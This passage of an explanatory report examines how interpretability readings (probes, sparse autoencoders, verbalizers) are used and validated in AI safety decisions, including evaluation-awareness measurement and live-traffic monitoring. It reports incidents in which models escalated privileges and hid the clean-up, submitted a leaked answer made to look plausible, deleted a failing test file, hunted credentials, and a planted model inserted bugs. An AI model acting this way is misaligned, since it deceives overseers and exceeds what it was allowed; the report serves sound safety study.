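Dingeto then continued training the small Pythia-160M with classifiers for common words. New probes for 64 chosen words reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. The model's loss increased by 0.010 nats, which is too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the increase was between 0.14 and 0.20 nats, which corresponds to 13% to 18% less probability on the correct token.

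At first, the 512 classifiers reached a low loss without making anything decodable by a fresh probe. Most of the words are absent from any one text, so the classifiers could score well by always answering "absent". Without an independent probe, the low loss would have been mistaken for success. Weighting the rare positive cases more heavily fixed the problem.

The benefit also largely disappears if developers fine-tune the model further without the classifiers. The AUROC of newly trained probes fell from about 0.99 to 0.84 after 250 steps, and after 2,000 steps it was only slightly higher than for the ordinary model. Realignment can't repair this, because the information is no longer linearly decodable. Using the classifiers on every tenth step preserved much of the benefit, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.90 for the two groups of words tested.

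RECAP also made verbalizers more accurate. Their claims about which words had appeared were true 44% of the time on the Pythia model trained with RECAP, compared with 6% on the ordinary one. Probes were still much better at recovering the words, and Dingeto found that an NLA's reconstruction score barely changes when a single claim is altered. Dingeto therefore recommends using probes to check a verbalizer's claims.

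These checks cover only content that developers name in advance. Monitoring was no better than on the ordinary model for common words outside the chosen 64. The chosen content can also be decodable even if the model doesn't use it. When Dingeto patched the relevant activations, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

The method is easiest to apply to facts that can be labelled automatically, such as whether a word appeared. To keep deception decodable, developers would need reliably labelled examples of deception, which lie detectors also lack. They also couldn't label examples of a hidden goal that nobody had thought of.

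## Who relies on these readings in safety decisions, and who checks them?

Developers already cite readings when they report on whether a new model is safe. The fullest public record comes from Anthropic, which publishes a system card, a report on a model's testing, with each major release. In its 2026 cards for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic uses SAEs, verbalizers and directions found with probe-like methods, often to look for things a model represents but doesn't write down. The main example is a model's suspicion that it is being tested.

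### Does the model suspect a test?

Before releasing a model, developers test how it behaves in staged situations. In one, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, and the developers see whether it blackmails him. If Claude holds back only because it suspects a test, its restraint is poor evidence of how it would behave in real use. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test, but an NLA's description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

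Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such descriptions to measure evaluation awareness. They picked 50 random tokens from each response, had the NLA describe the activation at each one, and had a language model judge whether the description referred to an evaluation. If even one did, they counted the whole transcript as showing awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them. That agreement validates the grading but not the accuracy of the descriptions. To test the descriptions, the team changed the model's circumstances in three ways that should have made it more or less suspicious that it was being evaluated.

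The team first compared tests with real use. Of 50 real transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, two counted as aware of being tested, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The team took this 4% as an approximate noise floor. Ten of 16 evaluations scored above 5%, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic gives some of the individual rates, including 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% on a test of destructive actions. The rate for ordinary conversations on claude.ai was less than 1%.

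The noise floor is shakier than it looks. Two cases in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.5% and 14%, so an evaluation that scores just above 5% may not differ from real use at all. Counting a transcript on the strength of one description also magnifies small errors. Suppose the NLA and the grader wrongly flag one description in 1,000, and the errors are independent. The share of transcripts flagged by mistake is then:

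1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 0.049

That is nearly 5%. The rates of 16% and 26% are too high to explain this way, but the verbalizer itself may have recognised the benchmark. One description read "Consistent with swebench task format". The verbalizer started as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it could identify a well-known benchmark from the text it recovered, whether or not the target model had drawn any conclusion from that text.

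Steering partly avoids this problem because it leaves the prompt unchanged. The researchers subtracted activations on a control prompt from activations on a prompt saying the model was being tested, then added or subtracted the difference at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the difference raised the NLA's measure of test awareness and subtracting it lowered the measure, even where the model never mentioned a test. So the NLA responds to something in the activations related to testing. But the researchers put it there, so this is weaker evidence about suspicions that arise without steering.

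For the last manipulation, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice question about a chemical spectrum became a chatty message from someone who had just made the compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise. A verbalizer that only recognised exam questions would have produced the same fall.

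The three results are unlikely to all be chance, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the measure is relative and uncalibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time. On the blackmail test, the NLA found awareness less often than the model openly stated it, and even tokens right next to an open statement had descriptions with no sign of it. This fits poorly with an earlier measurement in the system card for Opus 4.6, where Anthropic applied what it then called an activation oracle to 50 tokens per blackmail transcript and reported "very high rates" of unspoken awareness. The method is therefore better suited to comparing two versions of a test than to showing that a model doesn't suspect it is being tested.

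Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA to asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test, because the model might work out the answer only when asked, and a deceptive model might lie.

### Does the suspicion change behaviour?

Anthropic tries to answer this by steering against test awareness and rerunning its audits. For Opus 4.6, one of four steering vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Blackmail and two similar behaviours stayed near zero. Anthropic sees two possible explanations. Opus 4.6 may help with misuse more often in real use than the tests suggest, or wondering about a test may be part of how it recognises a dubious request, in which case it would do the same in real use.

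The controls were less reassuring for Opus 4.8. Steering with vectors unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, also increased misaligned behaviour, though by less. One of these control vectors reduced the model's open mentions of a test about as much as the test-related vectors did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 also reports that steering at this strength made the model's output measurably worse, which confounds the results to some degree because this damage alone may cause bad behaviour.

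For Mythos Preview, Anthropic read activations at the start of each of the model's turns. It found test awareness in 7.6% of audit turns, most of it unspoken, and couldn't classify another 9.4%. As a control, it checked 465 real coding sessions and found awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. This is a much better control than 50 transcripts, although Anthropic warns that false readings might be more common in real conversations with higher stakes, which many of the audits simulate.

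Anthropic also built a probe for test awareness, but its results were noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's. The card presents four transcripts that both tools flagged, including one about an attempt to buy enriched uranium on a darknet market. Anthropic reasonably has more confidence in these cases. But it chose them because the tools agreed, so they aren't evidence of how often the tools agree.

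### Explaining what a model did

Readings also helped Anthropic investigate incidents involving early versions of Mythos Preview. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files, found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and designed the code to disable itself afterwards. A comment in the code gave an innocent reason for the disabling, which was to keep later file comparisons clean. But SAE features for strategic manipulation were active during the clean-up, and the verbalizer's output described a "cleanup to avoid detection". The transcript also suggested concealment, since the model had called its own plan "sneaky".

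In another incident, a model ran too broad a search and found the answer to its task, which it had been told not to look at. It submitted the leaked number and reasoned openly that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so the cheating was visible without a reading tool. The readings were also used to argue that the original search was an accident, because no worrying features were active when the model wrote it. The circumstances support this, since the model was debugging something else at the time. The lack of active features adds little evidence, because an SAE can lack a feature for the relevant concept.

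Anthropic used that limitation to explain a disagreement between two tools. The model had been told to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files, but it deleted a test file that its fix had broken. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10% of tokens, but no SAE feature for a grader was active. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suggested that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. That may be right, but the comparison is a weak test if agreement counts as confirmation and disagreement counts against only one of the tools. The system prompt also mentioned a reward for passing tests, so the verbalizer's mentions of a grader could have come from that text.

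Anthropic didn't test whether thoughts about a grader influenced what the model did in these cases. Without such a test, an investigator can't tell which way an active feature pushed the model, as Anthropic's steering experiments on other incidents show. In one session, Mythos Preview hunted for login credentials while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model hunted less, because it more often stopped and refused.

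### Did a release depend on a reading?

Anthropic's safety decisions about Mythos Preview did not depend on readings of the model's internals. The company restricted the model to a small number of partners because tests showed that it could find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) argues that the model's risk was very low, and mentions only a "limited amount" of work on the internals of recent models as further reassurance. In case the model behaved differently when it recognised a test, the company relied mainly on monitoring its use inside Anthropic, where there was no test to recognise.

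Steering came second in that argument, so the argument did rely partly on a method based on activations. Anthropic judged the two safeguards together to be enough, but acknowledged that it had no direct evidence that steering would reliably expose misalignment that a model shows only when it believes a situation is real. It also hadn't used steering in its most realistic audits.

In the audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the readings mainly to help explain odd behaviour, such as the Russian replies and the rigged calculation, and confirmed those explanations with training data and other tools. It also compared SAE features between stages of training and found nothing particularly concerning. This part of the audit provided supporting evidence, but nothing in it was enough to justify release by itself.

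Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes from Opus 4.8's training and had an NLA describe 50 tokens in each. In around 5% of episodes, the descriptions indicated that the model was thinking about a grader although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. Anthropic says it is "not yet robustly confident" in the method and doesn't trust it to give precise rates. If one flagged description was enough to count an episode, a small error rate could account for much of the 5%, by the same calculation as above. Anthropic thinks the true rate could also be higher, because it sampled so few tokens. It based its risk assessment on other grounds, chiefly that Opus 4.8 was less capable than Mythos Preview and had shown no worse alignment in its tests.

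### Probes on live traffic

Probes add little computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed, so developers can run them on every conversation. Google DeepMind uses them to detect misuse of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on short inputs tended to fail on long ones, and that a probe worked best in combination with a language model that reads the text. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also combines linear probes with text classifiers, to block jailbreaks. Both systems look for harmful requests, which people can read and label. Deception is harder to detect, for the same reasons that deception probes are hard to evaluate, and it may also be much rarer.

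Rarity alone can swamp a good detector. Suppose a model has a million conversations and deceives the user in 100 of them. A detector catches 95% of the deceptive conversations and raises a false alarm on 1% of the honest ones:

true alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Only about one alarm in 106 is real. That is tolerable for triage, where an alarm only prompts a closer look. Reviewers would read 10,094 conversations instead of a million and could still find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. At five minutes each, that would take about 840 hours. Blocking every flagged conversation automatically would be harder to justify, because it would interrupt 9,999 honest ones. Checking the flagged conversations with a second detector that was equally accurate and made independent errors would leave about 90 deceptive conversations and 100 honest ones. The second detector would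 help much less if it tended to make the same errors as the first.

The same detector can't prove that the model is safe. A model that never deceived anyone would be expected to trigger 10,000 false alarms, and chance would typically move that number up or down by about 100. The deceptive model triggers 10,094 alarms, so the total doesn't show whether there is any deception, and someone has to read the flagged conversations. If reviewers find nothing, the detector may have missed the deception. The 95% detection rate comes from examples that researchers could label. At the rates Hollinsworth and colleagues measured for lies nobody had requested, 2% and 9%, the detector would catch between two and nine of the 100 deceptive conversations.

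Anthropic uses SAE features to help choose which training transcripts people review. Its monitoring records how strongly features for concepts such as cheating and deception respond to each sampled transcript, and flags a transcript if a feature reaches the top 1% of a calibration set. Claude sorts the flagged transcripts and discards those where, for example, the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then review the worst. In one transcript found this way, Mythos Preview was searching the file system for its grading criteria. In a related investigation that started from transcripts already flagged as concerning, Opus 4.8 described an image that wasn't there while a "missing attachment" feature was active.

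A reviewer can confirm both of these from the transcript, so a false alarm only wastes the reviewer's time. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring had revealed, but it never rewarded or penalised the model for its feature activations. Doing so could have taught the model to evade the monitoring.

NLAs take too much compute for this kind of work because they write hundreds of tokens for every activation they read. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, its main monitor for use inside the company was Opus 4.6, which read what the model had written, not its activations.

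### Who checks the readings?

Mostly, the developer both relies on these readings and checks them. Anthropic trains the tools, applies them to models that outsiders can't inspect, and has other Claude models grade the results. To look for errors in its graders, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts for two of the most important uses of Claude as a judge, monitoring training and scoring the behavioural audit. They chose some of the transcripts without using the judge's scores. They found few important misses and no sign that one model was covering for another.

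Anthropic also tests its audits on models it has deliberately made misaligned. By April 2026 it had run four such exercises, and the audits had caught the problem in the first three. The fourth audit missed a model that inserted bugs into code only after being used several times with the same memory file. Anthropic points out that its other monitoring caught the harmful behaviour, and that the model wouldn't have shown it in the company's current internal use. Still, a real model could have a trigger that nobody thought to try. Only one of the major exercises used a problem that the researchers had gone to great lengths to make hard to discover.

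Anthropic gave several outside groups, including government bodies, access to Mythos Preview to test for cyber risks, loss of control, dangerous weapons and manipulation. The UK AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs tested Opus 4.8, though Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. These groups tested the models' behaviour and capabilities rather than whether a verbalizer's descriptions are true. Anthropic will also show some outside reviewers the passages it removed from its public risk report and ask them whether the removals were appropriate.

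Most independent tests of the reading tools have therefore used open models with between a few billion and 70 billion parameters. Results may not carry over between these models and stronger ones. The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B confabulates far more than Anthropic's own results suggest the NLA for Opus 4.6 does, but only Anthropic can run the Opus 4.6 one. Some tests can't be repeated on a stronger model. For example, Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that Qwen3-8B doesn't report, but Claude Opus 4.8 can report much of that knowledge. Even their work wasn't fully independent, since one of them works at Anthropic and the other was in its fellowship programme.

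The rules leave validation largely to the developers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, is voluntary. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far they involved outside evaluators. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to run valid and reproducible evaluations, which could cover readings used as evidence. Neither the law nor the code sets a maximum error rate for probes or names a control that verbalizers must pass.

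### Can a reading certify a model as safe?

The case for using these tools is that behaviour alone may not be enough to show whether a model is safe. Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour aren't robust to a model that only pretends to be aligned. Many developers also read a model's written reasoning, but this may be getting less informative. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows. If so, auditors will need other evidence, and activations are an obvious source. But the institute concluded that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

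Neel Nanda leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and worked on the Gemini probes. In his 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argued against expecting certification, mainly because researchers can't show that something is absent from a model when their tools capture only part of what it computes. He doesn't think studying behaviour is reliable enough either, and recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of defence. On the evidence so far, this position is more defensible than expecting certification, and it is close to what Anthropic does.

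Others doubt the audits as a whole. Anthropic argued that its assessment would probably have detected consistent misaligned goals in Mythos Preview, but Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has questioned how reliable such assessments are. Redwood also considers them less critical for now, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. Anthropic carried out a 24-hour review before wider internal use of the model, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology concludes from this that control should depend less on testing before deployment.

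An incident involving a later model, Claude Mythos 5, strengthened these doubts. Anthropic wrote afterward that its auditing before release had given it no warning of misalignment this severe. That statement concerns the whole audit, not the reading tools in particular, but an auditor who had taken a clean result as proof of safety would have been wrong.
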